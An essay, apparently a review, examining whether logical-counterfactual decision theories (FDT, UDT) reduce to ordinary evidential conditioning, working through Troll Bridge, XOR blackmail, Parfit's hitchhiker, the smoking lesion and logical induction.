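Even so, Demski rejects permissive CDT because of the Dutch book argument against agents whose counterfactual and conditional values differ. Eisenstat, who had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, eventually accepted that argument too.

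The opposite position, the *inferential* theory, treats an action like new information. Demski thinks it is probably wrong because of Troll Bridge. If an agent has proved "if I cross, the bridge explodes" and adds "I cross" to what it knows, it has to conclude that the bridge explodes. Almost any version of the theory allows this inference, so an agent that follows it won't cross.

Demski's own proposal combines the two. Counterfactual values should match conditional values in fact, but they need not match within every hypothetical.

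Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations both value crossing at 10 and staying at 0. Because the two agree, the Dutch book cannot exploit the agent. The Troll Bridge argument begins by supposing that E has a proof. Under that supposition, the conditional value of crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual value can stay at 10, and the agent acts on the counterfactual value. It crosses because crossing looks best, the troll does nothing, and the payoff is 10. Supposing that E has a proof therefore no longer leads to the conclusion that E is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Without this route to a proof of E, the conditional value of crossing can stay at 10 too. The two values differ only under the supposition that E has a proof, which never arises in practice.

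The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two values differ. Demski thinks such a troll would be punishing everyone who decides differently from EDT. EDT agents don't cross either, so nobody could cross safely, and staying would clearly be correct.

The proposal complicates the reduction claim. For this agent, counterfactual and conditional values are equal, as the claim requires. But rewriting the agent's program to act on the conditional values instead would let it prove E. Its value for crossing would then drop to −10, and it would stay. When an agent reasons about its own program, its probabilities depend on which operation it uses, so swapping one operation for the other can change those probabilities.

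Demski has not constructed a theory that works this way. It would need constraints strong enough to bring the two sets of values together as the agent learns, but weak enough that a proof of E does not lower the counterfactual value of crossing. The example assumes that the agent starts with the right values, which does not explain where they come from.

Part of the difficulty, which Demski's argument from experimentation also faced, is that an agent that one-boxes in the $10 Newcomb problem can go on believing that two-boxing would have paid $11. If that belief dominates a logical inductor, the price of the counterfactual moves towards 11 after the agent one-boxes, and a trader who bet that two-boxing would pay $1 probably loses money. If the bet had been *conditional* on two-boxing, the trader would have got the stake back.

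One of Demski's ideas is therefore to base decisions on a new kind of conditional bet. A market normally builds a conditional bet from two separate bets. To bet that the bridge holds given that the agent crosses, a trader buys a share in "the agent crosses and the bridge holds", along with enough shares in "the agent does not cross" to recover the stake if the agent stays. A proof of E makes the first share worthless, so the conditional probability drops to 0. Demski would instead sell the bet as a single contract that pays out if the agent crosses safely and refunds the stake if it stays. A proof of E would not automatically change the contract's price. A trader who bet on an explosion would only get refunds while the agent stayed, and would lose money if the agent crossed safely.

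This would mean giving up the ratio formula even where P(a) is positive. Philosophers who reject the formula as a definition usually still accept it in those cases, so Demski calls the change radical. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, but it could also cross because the contracts favoured crossing, and that would block the proof. Demski admits that the bundled contract "sounds like a huge hack".

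A critic of the proposal asked how its counterfactual reasoning should work. If that reasoning has its own rules of inference, they may amount to another logic, X. A troll could then blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent, and the original argument would apply again inside X. Demski considers this a serious concern. The answer is to keep X too weak to carry out the argument, but then the agent must learn mostly from experience which counterfactuals are sensible, and an agent with unsuitable starting beliefs might still refuse to cross.

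### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Several people who commented on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One argued from the agent's point of view: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, so the bridge blows up; therefore it is better not to cross.

Demski first replied with an example from chess. A player sees that putting the queen in danger leads to checkmate in four moves. But only poor players put their queen in danger, and a poor player would spoil the checkmate, so the player decides against the move. Later in the discussion, Demski conceded that this inference can be reasonable, since someone whose skill varies from day to day might be right to distrust moves that look attractive mainly on bad days.

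The remaining complaint is that the agent at the bridge argues in a circle. The chess player has some independent reason to think the move is a sign of poor play, but the probabilistic agent has no such reason to think that crossing is foolish. It relies entirely on a proof, and that proof works only because the agent would act on it. Demski allows that the proof-based agent may have a better excuse, since it can never know that crossing is safe and so would cross only if something had gone wrong.

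Another commenter distinguished between watching the agent and being the agent. An observer who knows the program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that the agent's logic is unsound and expect an explosion. The commenter argued that the agent's conditional belief is therefore right for an observer but wrong for making the decision, and Demski agreed. This is close to the old complaint that an EDT agent chooses actions for the news they give rather than for their effects, though here the news is about arithmetic.

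Supporters of proof-based decision theory can answer that the agent is perfectly reasonable to think its action controls whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. Demski accepts that the case against their theory depends almost entirely on whether this belief is unreasonable. The belief seems hard to defend for the probabilistic agent, because an agent with the same initial confidence in its logic but a different decision rule could cross and collect the 10.

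The result also seems to depend on small details of the program. Commenters noted that the first version fails if the agent's last line is "return cross" instead of "return stay", because the agent might then cross without having proved anything. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's sanity depended on an arbitrary default, and that the problem returns if the troll also punishes an agent that reaches its last line. Likewise, in the probabilistic version, if the agent breaks ties by crossing, the troll can treat a tie as a bad reason. A commenter then suggested an agent that searches through every possible payoff, including −10, so that the default hardly matters. Demski showed that the argument still works for this agent, and the commenter agreed.

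If the troll is adjusted to suit each agent, critics may object that no agent could pass. One critic said that an agent crosses for a bad reason if it crosses when there is a proof that crossing is bad, and argued that a troll using this definition would defeat agents with almost any kind of counterfactual. Demski replied that this definition already assumes that proofs are the right way to evaluate actions. A fair troll should respond only to reasons that supporters of the theory being criticized would call bad.

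The same critic suggested that an EDT agent could avoid the trap by deciding not to think about it, or by restoring its earlier beliefs after finding the proof. Demski objected that ordinary EDT has to finish calculating its expectations before it acts, so an agent that chooses when to stop thinking needs an additional theory for making that choice. The troublesome proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its other conclusions were still unreliable. Restoring earlier beliefs can also harm the agent. Suppose someone will punish the agent for taking any action except one, but only if the agent has at some point realised this. An agent that realises this and then restores its earlier beliefs no longer knows which action is safe, but will still be punished for choosing wrongly.

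Critics have also called the problem too artificial to decide anything. A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* doubted that it could matter to real agents, whose beliefs are never perfectly consistent, and compared it to a theorem about rockets that holds only for perfectly shaped orbits. Demski does not claim that such cases are common, but argues that the problem affects any agent whose expectations agree with the proofs it finds. Artificiality is a weak defence of the reduction claim, because a claim that two operations are the same must also hold in unusual cases.

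Demski takes seriously the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard to solve and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to it. All the versions with logical agents rely on some form of the chicken rule, but dropping the rule to avoid the problem would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. An agent without the rule would need another way to exclude spurious proofs, and Demski suggests that this might take a full account of logical counterfactuals.

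## Which decision problems separate the two approaches once other differences are removed?

Ordinary conditioning and graph surgery seem to disagree in Troll Bridge, but most arguments against EDT use more familiar problems about blackmailers, hitchhikers and smokers. These arguments compare an EDT agent that supposes an act and uses everything it has observed with an LDT agent that supposes a policy and sets its observations aside. When the two agents disagree, any of the differences between them could be responsible.

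A test of the reduction claim must give both agents the same prior and the same policies to choose from. The prior leaves out the observation that the policy responds to, but it includes what the agent knows about its own program. One agent then conditions on "my algorithm has this policy". The other uses graph surgery, which sets the policy in a graph and recomputes whatever depends on it. Surgery is a more useful comparison than proof-based decision theory, which already agrees with conditioning wherever the ratio formula for conditional probability applies and a proof is available.

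### Termites, a desert and a coin

Soares and Fallenstein devised the termite problem, also called XOR blackmail, to show that others can exploit EDT agents. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. Suppose the chance that the rumour is true is 1%. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether there are termites and foresees how the owner would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

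- the house has no termites, and the owner will pay;
- the house has termites, and the owner will not pay.

An EDT agent conditions on having received the letter. Given the letter, if the agent pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000, and if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000, so it pays.

Now let the agent condition on whole policies, using its beliefs from before the letter. If its policy is to pay, there is a 1% chance of termites, in which case no letter comes and the damage costs $1,000,000. There is a 99% chance of no termites, in which case the letter comes and the agent pays $1,000. The expected losses are:

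- paying: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990;
- refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

The agent refuses to pay. If the prior probability of termites is p, a policy of paying costs an extra (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, so refusing is better whenever p is below 1. This is also the conclusion given on Arbital.

Surgery gives the same two figures, because the policy affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. The two agents even agree about what would have happened under a different policy. Suppose the house has termites and the letter has come. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent says that if its policy had been to pay, the letter would never have come. Conditioning the prior on termites and a policy of paying gives the same answer. A CDT agent also refuses to pay, but it says the letter would have come anyway, which would mean that a perfect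 predictor had made a mistake.

This agreement depends on both agents starting from the beliefs they held before the letter arrived. If both first update on the letter, the agent that conditions pays. The other can treat its new opinion about termites as fixed and independent of its own output, which leaves it no reason to pay. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Scott Garrabrant named XOR blackmail as a problem that separates EDT from CDT when neither is updateless. LDT is usually updateless, so it is fairer to compare the agents using their earlier beliefs.

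In another blackmail problem, a blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. EDT and CDT both pay, because paying is cheaper once the program is running. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she wrongly starts it against 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of paying then costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so conditioning and surgery both recommend refusing. If her error rate were above 0.1%, both would recommend paying.

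Parfit's hitchhiker is the reverse case, in which the updated agent refuses and the updateless one pays. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the driver wants $1,000 on arrival, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. An EDT agent already in town saves $1,000 by refusing, and if it learned that it was going to refuse, it would conclude that the driver had misread its face. From the prior, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while refusing has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so both matched agents pay.

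In counterfactual mugging, the mugger asks for $100 if a coin lands heads, and gives $10,000 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent has to forget more to pay here than in the hitchhiker problem. The hitchhiker's rescue depends on the agent's policy, so an agent that forgets only what is downstream of its policy will pay the driver. The coin toss doesn't depend on the policy, so the agent pays the mugger only if it forgets the toss too. Demski pointed out in the 2021 exchange that TDT refuses to pay, although it uses logical counterfactuals. Replacing conditioning with logical counterfactuals is therefore not enough to make an agent pay. An agent that conditions on its policy from the prior pays without them, because paying then beats refusing by 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average.

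### Verdicts as commitments

These results fit an argument in Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026). Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. Schmied proposes a general promise, the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who makes this promise pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer, just as an FDT agent does. They can still call the act itself irrational, and they don't have to believe that they are changing the past.

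Schmied tests this on a version of Will MacAskill's Bomb problem. An agent is alone at the end of the universe and must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Right contains a glitter bomb, which would take hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put a real bomb in Left if it expected the agent to take Right on seeing the bomb, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent looks into Left and sees a bomb.

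FDT recommends taking Left, and several critics consider this a decisive objection to it. Conditioning on policies from the prior gives the same recommendation. A policy of taking Right guarantees the cleaning, while a policy of taking Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, so both matched agents choose Left unless death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as cleaning. Anyone who finds that absurd is objecting to updatelessness, and the objection applies equally to updateless EDT.

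Schmied thinks that EDT with the great commitment "just works", and treats the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals as a separate question. Schmied is right to separate them, because the commitment specifies which prior an agent should use but not how it should suppose a policy. To find out which promise would have been good to make, the agent still has to estimate what would follow from each possible promise, using either ordinary or logical conditioning.

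Schmied acknowledges that a promise made today gives no reason to honour forecasts made yesterday, but thinks this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has modelled them closely enough. More fundamentally, Schmied believes that one cannot avoid the metaphysical questions in the end, and so does not accept the reframing as a final account. Wei Dai objected that the reframing gives up the word "rational" too early. Dai would like a theory on which one should always do what is rational, and would not settle for forcing one's future self to be irrational unless such a theory had been ruled out. Schmied replied that the reframing was mainly a way to start a conversation.

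### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion seems to be better evidence against conditioning because the agent has no surprising observation to forget. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If an EDT agent treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining as a sure sign of not having it, the expected value of smoking is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and that of abstaining is $990,000, so the agent abstains. The figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem.

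The tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed, relies on the agent noticing its own desire to smoke. Suppose that 1,000 people have the lesion and 1,000 do not. The desire, or "tickle", affects 900 of the first group and 100 of the second. People who feel it smoke 80% of the time, and everyone else smokes 20% of the time:

| | Have the lesion | Do not have it | Share with the lesion |
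|---|---|---|---|
| All smokers | 740 | 260 | 74% |
| All abstainers | 260 | 740 | 26% |
| Smokers who feel the desire | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Abstainers who feel the desire | 180 | 20 | 90% |

Someone who knows nothing about their own desires should regard smoking as bad news. But once they notice a desire to smoke, they already know that they have a 90% chance of having the lesion, and smoking doesn't change that. Conditioning on the act then gives an EDT agent no reason to abstain, so it smokes.

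An agent that knows its algorithm has even less to learn from its choice. Arbital makes this point about the version involving toxoplasmosis, an infection with a cat parasite. If infected and uninfected agents have slightly different utility functions, each agent can read its utility function in its own program and has already taken account of what that implies about infection. Arbital concedes that FDT is not always a good description of human beings, who cannot read themselves in this way. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a post defending the evidential approach, denies that the tickle defence applies to the standard medical version of such problems and stresses how much depends on exactly what each agent knows. These doubts matter less for the reduction claim, which is about an agent that does know its algorithm.

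The FDT paper is not quite consistent about how EDT handles the smoking lesion. The abstract lists it as a problem on which FDT achieves more utility than EDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares later call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They concede that EDT can handle it with a tickle defence, and that an EDT agent can "rightfully claim abuse" because the problem gives the agent false beliefs. If everyone in the population followed EDT and abstained, smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For the correlation to be real, the agent has to live among people who decide differently, and know neither this nor its own desires.

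Even the paper's formal model of the problem doesn't separate surgery on a function's output from conditioning on that output. The model has two decision functions, one for agents that like smoking and one for agents that mildly dislike it. The lesion determines which function an agent runs, and the agent cannot tell which one that is. Under surgery on the output of the smoking-liking function, smoking is better by p × $1,000, where p is the probability of having the lesion. Conditioning on "the smoking-liking function outputs smoking" gives the same difference, as long as this statement is not evidence about the other function's output. The statement is a mathematical fact about a function, so it is not evidence about whether anyone has the lesion. The EDT agent in the paper abstains because it conditions on its act, which is evidence about which function it runs.

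A possible objection to the tickle defence is that it can also make EDT take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. In the 2021 exchange, Demski expected an EDT agent to learn to two-box unless the predictor knows more about the agent's choice than the agent does.

Suppose an agent knows its desires but hasn't yet worked out its output. The lesion affects the inputs to the decision, which the agent already knows, so its output is no further evidence about the lesion. A good predictor's forecast depends on the output itself, so the output is still evidence about the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish lesions from predictors by giving them different arrows in a graph, but here ordinary conditioning makes the same distinction without one.

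Arbital also constructs a version to which the tickle defence does not apply. It has the same structure as termite blackmail, with reported statistics in place of the letter. A powerful being tells a mixed group of agents that, purely by coincidence, 20% of the types who pet the cat after hearing this are infected, compared with 10% of the types who do not. After hearing the figures, an agent that conditions on its type has a reason not to pet the cat. An LDT agent reasons that if its type behaved differently, the being would have reported different figures and its own chance of infection would be the same, so it pets the cat. But petting and infection are independent under the prior, so an agent that conditions on its policy before hearing the report also pets the cat.

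### Paying for more bad news

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) gives a more recent counterexample that needs neither a predictor nor ignorance of one's desires. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. On heads they will release their prisoner, John, and on tails they will torture him. Before they do either, John goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it will be red in any later round. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he has just seen red.

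Paying cannot affect the coin, and no later decision depends on the light. But if John refuses, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, the red light in front of him may be one he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence of tails, and Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his confidence falls to about 86.7%. An EDT agent therefore pays if it cares far more about avoiding torture than about a dollar.

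The exact figure comes from a version in which another coin toss decides which round's light is bright and which is dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. Without this detail, some philosophers would say that John learns only that he sees red at least once. On that view, the probability of torture is about 84% whether he pays or refuses, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar. With the detail, paying is better news under all the major theories of belief about one's own place in time.

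Counting the red flashes explains the drop. Imagine 1,000 prisoners whose coin landed tails and 1,000 whose coin landed heads:

| | Red flashes after tails | Red flashes after heads | Share after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refuse | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| All pay | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

The kidnappers torture 1,000 prisoners in either case. The payers just see more red lights, which makes each one less alarming.

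The tickle defence does not help, because the correlation is with what John actually does, not with any desire he could notice. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that EDT goes wrong by letting an act change the probability of things the act cannot influence. Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his money.

The matched agent that conditions also refuses to pay. Before the first light, the coin has a 50% chance of landing tails whatever John's policy is, so P(torture | pay on red) and P(torture | refuse on red) are both one half. Paying on red costs $2 if the first light is red, which has probability 0.5, and $1 if only the second is red, which has probability 0.09. The expected cost is therefore $1.09, while refusing costs nothing. The example is a good objection to classic EDT, its stated target, but the conditional probability becomes misleading only after John has updated on a red light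 whose frequency depends on his policy.

Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* gives an independent reason not to combine updating with EDT or FDT. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a subject once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory in between. Under one popular rule, she considers tails twice as likely as heads on waking. An EDT agent that follows this rule also expects its bet on tails to pay off twice, because it will make the same bet at both wakings. It therefore bets at odds of 4 to 1 when it should bet at 2 to 1. Hebbar expects FDT to have the same problem, since it too counts the acts of several agents as results of one decision. The paper proposes that agents using either theory never update on observations.

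### When something else writes the algorithm

The participant who first proposed the reduction, in the discussion of Ahmed's bet, also looked for a possible counterexample. An agent runs a program that always takes a red box. If there are going to be cosmic rays, another program rewrites the agent so that it takes a green box instead. Is the agent's choice of box evidence about what happens in outer space, or does it even determine what happens there?

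Suppose the rays would do $100 of harm and the green box contains $1 more than the red one. Conditional on "my algorithm outputs red", there are no rays, so an agent that conditions on this statement gives up the extra dollar because outputting red is evidence that there are no rays. An agent that uses surgery seems to choose green, since its output has no effect on the rays.

The disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "my algorithm". If the phrase means "whichever program turns out to be running in me", then learning its output reveals which program that is, just as smoking reveals which decision function an agent runs in the FDT paper's model. But an agent that knows its algorithm can refer to a particular text. If it can see that it is running the original text, it already knows that nothing rewrote it and that there are no rays, and this remains true on the supposition that the original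 text outputs green. Conditioning then favours green as well. (A program that *always* outputs red gives green a probability of zero, of course, and the ratio formula fails for the familiar reason.)

The case came from a harder one in Treutlein's *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017), where the being that offers Newcomb's boxes also created the agent. It tossed a coin on the day it created the agent. If the coin landed heads, it put the million in the opaque box and built an agent that would take only that box. If the coin landed tails, it left the opaque box empty and built an agent that would take both boxes. Treutlein argues that EDT correctly takes one box, while TDT takes both because a coin is not a decision algorithm and the agent's output cannot influence it.

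This agent cannot tell how the coin landed by reading its own source code, because the creator could have chosen that code after either result, depending on what the code outputs. A commenter pointed out that the agent can prove "if my algorithm one-boxes, the box is full", and concluded that a self-interested UDT agent takes one box and an altruistic one is indifferent.

Both conclusions also follow from ordinary conditioning. Before the toss, heads has a probability of one half whatever the program outputs. The output determines only whether the creator would build the program after heads or after tails. An agent that cares only about itself prefers to be the one built after heads. An agent that cares equally about whoever gets built is indifferent, because there will be a rich one-boxer after heads and a poor two-boxer after tails whatever it outputs. Surgery gives the same results if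 the graph includes an arrow showing that the creator picks programs by their outputs. TDT two-boxes only if the graph omits that arrow.

Another commenter doubted that the case tests decision theories, and imagined three teachers, one each for CDT, EDT and LDT, who each raise one child built after heads and one built after tails. Whatever the lessons, every teacher has one rich child who took one box and one poor child who took both. Treutlein answered that the creator could also have determined which theory each child would find convincing. This is a fair reply, but on either account the case gives no reason to think that logical and ordinary conditioning differ.

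### Blackmail that rests on a logical fact

In all the cases so far, the agents agree if they decide as they would have before some observation. Logical XOR blackmail is an attempt to construct a case with no such earlier time. The agent has proved that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. In Hebbar's version, it found the proof very early in its life, before it had heard of updatelessness.

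If the prior already contains the proof, going back to the prior changes nothing. An agent that conditions still burns the money, and one that uses surgery still keeps it, because burning it has no logical influence on dying. Both agents choose among the same policies and have the same prior, and the ratio formula still works if both options have positive probability, so this case still separates the two approaches when their other differences are removed.

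This problem separates surgery from conditioning, but it doesn't separate all of LDT from conditioning. A proof-based agent can derive "if I burn the money, I live" and "if I keep it, I die" directly from what it has proved, so it burns the $10 too. Troll Bridge divides LDT in the same way, and proof-based decision theory again gives the same answer as EDT.

Hebbar considers several responses. Someone with strong evidential intuitions may burn the money. Someone else may keep it, either because burning it would not prevent their death or because, before they found the proof, they would have wanted to commit to keeping it. Keeping it for the second reason makes the agent updateless about logic as well as about observations, and it restores the agreement. If dying and burning were independent in the agent's beliefs before the proof, conditioning on those beliefs shows that burning costs $10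 and achieves nothing. But it's unclear why an agent should be bound by a commitment that it never made and could not have understood before the proof. A variant defines the agent's present state of belief more narrowly, leaving out its memories, so that its state before the proof still counts as its own.

One can also reject the story. Hebbar doubts that an agent that never updates on observations could be in this position, and if so, the one case in this group that separates the two operations may be impossible. Hebbar adds that one might still want the right answer to an impossible case, on the view that whether a decision is correct shouldn't depend on whether a conceivable situation can occur.

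### What the 2021 exchange concluded

The 2021 exchange began when Joe Carlsmith asked for a case in which FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts. Nick Beckstead, also of Open Philanthropy, suggested the smoking lesion. Demski answered that EDT and CDT do the same thing there, and that examples are harder to find than people realise. He said that to make an evidential theory and a counterfactual one really differ, "we have to go to Troll Bridge", where EDT fails and variants of FDT often succeed. Garrabrant added that the updateless versions disagree only if the agent has odd, non-Bayesian beliefs.

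The matched cases largely support them. Blackmail, the hitchhiker, the mugging and John's light depend on updating, while the lesion and the cosmic rays depend on whether the agent knows which algorithm it runs. Garrabrant's condition may be slightly too strong, since the agent in logical XOR blackmail breaks no rule of probability. But the agent's beliefs are odd in another way, because it is certain that two facts are linked and has no explanation for the link.

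The table gives each verdict for an agent that assigns every option a positive probability. In the last two columns, the agents start from the same prior and know their own programs. The surgery verdict for Troll Bridge also depends on the assumption, which seems natural, that the soundness of the agent's logic is upstream of its choice.

| Problem | EDT, supposing an act after its observations | Conditioning on a policy | Surgery on a policy |
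|---|---|---|---|
| Termite blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuses to pay | Pays | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses to pay | Pays | Pays |
| Bomb | Takes Right | Takes Left | Takes Left |
| Smoking lesion | Abstains if unaware of its desires, otherwise smokes | Smokes | Smokes |
| John and the red light | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Cosmic rays | Takes red if unsure which program it runs | Takes green | Takes green |
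| Coin-toss creation, self-interested agent | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Logical XOR blackmail, proof not in the prior | Burns the $10 | Keeps the $10 | Keeps the $10 |
| Logical XOR blackmail, proof in the prior | Burns the $10 | **Burns the $10** | **Keeps the $10** |
| Troll Bridge | Stays | **Stays** | **Crosses** |

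## Does the reduction work for agents who do not know all logical consequences?

An agent that knows every consequence of its source code already knows what it will choose, which is what produced the zero probabilities. Real agents know much less. *Logical Induction* distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the input came from a coin toss you didn't see, your uncertainty about the output is *empirical*, and only an observation can remove it. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and you haven't done the calculation, your uncertainty is *logical*, and you can remove it by thinking for longer.

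A deliberating agent can be logically uncertain about itself. It may have the full text of its algorithm without having run it to the end, so it can assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to the statement "my algorithm outputs a". The ratio formula for conditional probability then applies.

The standard rules of probability forbid this because they require certainty about every theorem. An agent could relax this requirement for theorems it has not yet proved, but that doesn't determine what probability it should give the digit before it has a proof.

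### Wei Dai's formula

Dai left this problem open in *Towards a New Decision Theory* and wrote a decision rule with a placeholder for the solution. The agent has source code S and an input X, which contains its memories and everything it perceives. It cares about a list of programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, any of which might describe the universe. Let E be a list of complete histories, one for each program. The agent returns the output Y that maximises

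Σ P_Y(E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all such lists and U(E) is the utility of E. P_Y is a probability distribution over histories, with a separate one for each possible output. It comes from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates what would follow if S returned Y, without having to prove it.

Dai applied the formula to counterfactual mugging by writing the situation as a program that calls S in one place and a predictor of S in another. Suppose the agent uses its mathematical intuition to assign a forecast of "pays" probability q₁ if S pays and q₀ if S refuses. With a fair coin, a demand for $100 and a prize of $10,000, the expected value of paying is 5,000(q₁ − q₀) − 50 dollars higher than that of refusing. The agent therefore pays if q₁ exceeds q₀ by more than one percentage point.

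The agent could calculate the distribution P_Y by graph surgery or by ordinary conditioning, and the subscript does not specify which. Dai prefers conditioning and says that UDT was originally specified that way, with the agent taking a probability distribution that includes logical uncertainty and conditioning it on "source code S outputs Y". Dai finds this simpler and more elegant than FDT's causal-style graphs and knows of no compelling argument for the graphs, but also says that the evidential version has unresolved problems and supports research on the causal one. On Dai's account, the reduction is true of UDT by design, but someone still has to supply the distribution.

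Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule explicitly as a conditional expectation. In UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, an agent that observes o takes the action a that maximises

E(u | π*(o) = a).

Here u is utility, π* is the agent's own name for its policy, and the expectation uses the agent's prior. To the agent, "π*(o) = a" means roughly "I do a" and is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, though it would be one or the other to somebody who knew the policy in full. One of their theorems assumes that the agent is certain its action maximises this expectation, without knowing which action that is. An agent can therefore know its decision rule and still condition on each possible output.

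The "statement" the agent conditions on also matters. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice. It forgets its first choice before making the second, but it always knows which choice it is making. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is green with probability g regardless of what it presses now, the expected payoff in dollars is 10g for green and 5(1 − g) for red. It therefore presses red if g is below one third, and may do so both times. UDT 1.1 avoids this by conditioning on a whole policy, such as "green both times".

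### Prices for mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* provides the kind of distribution Dai needed. The distribution consists of the prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on day n represents a probability of 50% that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process lists more and more theorems.

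Each trader must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This weakens the usual requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against a rational agent. A bookie with unlimited computing power could still exploit a logical inductor, but only by using mathematical facts that the inductor's prices do not yet reflect.

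If shares in statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling them and gain about 10 cents per share on average, since about one in ten would cost the trader a dollar. To prevent this, the prices must settle near 10 cents, assuming that no efficient method predicts the digits. Prices must also come to respect logical relations before the deductive process has confirmed them. For example, a program can't return both 0 and 1 on the same input, so the prices of "it returns 0" and "it returns 1" should add up to at most about $1, even before anyone has run the program.

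Garrabrant and co-authors give an algorithm that computes such prices and prove that the prices become fully consistent in the limit. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It wastes computing power, most of its guarantees concern the long run, and it does not make decisions.

To make decisions using logical induction, an agent on day n can apply the ratio formula to that day's prices. The price of "I take the $10 and I get $10", divided by the price of "I take the $10", gives the conditional probability of getting $10. Both actions can have positive prices because the prices are set before the agent finishes choosing, and the deductive process reveals the choice only later. But if the agent always chooses the same way, trading will push the price of the other action towards zero. The ratio may still be defined, but it will be based on very little experience,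 so these agents have often needed to explore.

Replying to MacAskill's critique of FDT, Demski said that logical induction largely answers the objection that no probability function can be uncertain about logic. But Demski added that logical induction had so far produced only a "logically uncertain evidential conditional", which is closer in spirit to EDT and behaves like FDT in some problems but not in general. When an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the logical inductor's traders can learn that the two outputs always match, so conditioning on the agent's cooperation makes the copy's cooperation almost certain. Newcomb's problem is less straightforward because the answer depends on how much the predictor knows.

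### Learning to predict oneself

Demski expects an EDT agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly to learn to take both boxes, unless the predictor knows more about the agent's act than the agent does. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski added that the agent might take one box at first, because a prior that favours simple hypotheses may link its act to similar things elsewhere.

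The agent learns to take both because of *screening off*, another name for conditional independence: once it predicts itself as well as the predictor does, its act tells it nothing more about the forecast. Suppose an agent's credence that it will take one box is 90% on some days and 10% on others, and that both figures are accurate. The predictor can see this credence but nothing else, and fills the opaque box on the 90% days. Over 1,000 days of each kind, the results are:

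| Credence in taking one box | Days it takes one box | Days it takes both | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 100 | Always full |
| 10% | 100 | 900 | Always empty |

Over all 2,000 days, the opaque box is full on 90% of the days when the agent takes one box and on 10% of the days when it takes both. If the agent conditions only on its act, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. But the agent also knows its own credence that it will take one box. On days when that credence is 90%, the opaque box is full, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. On days when it is 10%, the opaque box is empty, so taking one box is worth $0 and taking both is worth $1,000. Taking both is always better by $1,000, so the agent starts to do it every day. Its credence in taking one box then falls, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty,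 and the agent gets $1,000 a day.

A stronger predictor would fill the box on the 900 days when the agent takes one box and leave it empty on the other 100. The agent's credence would then not screen off its act from the forecast, and conditioning would favour one box even on a 90% day.

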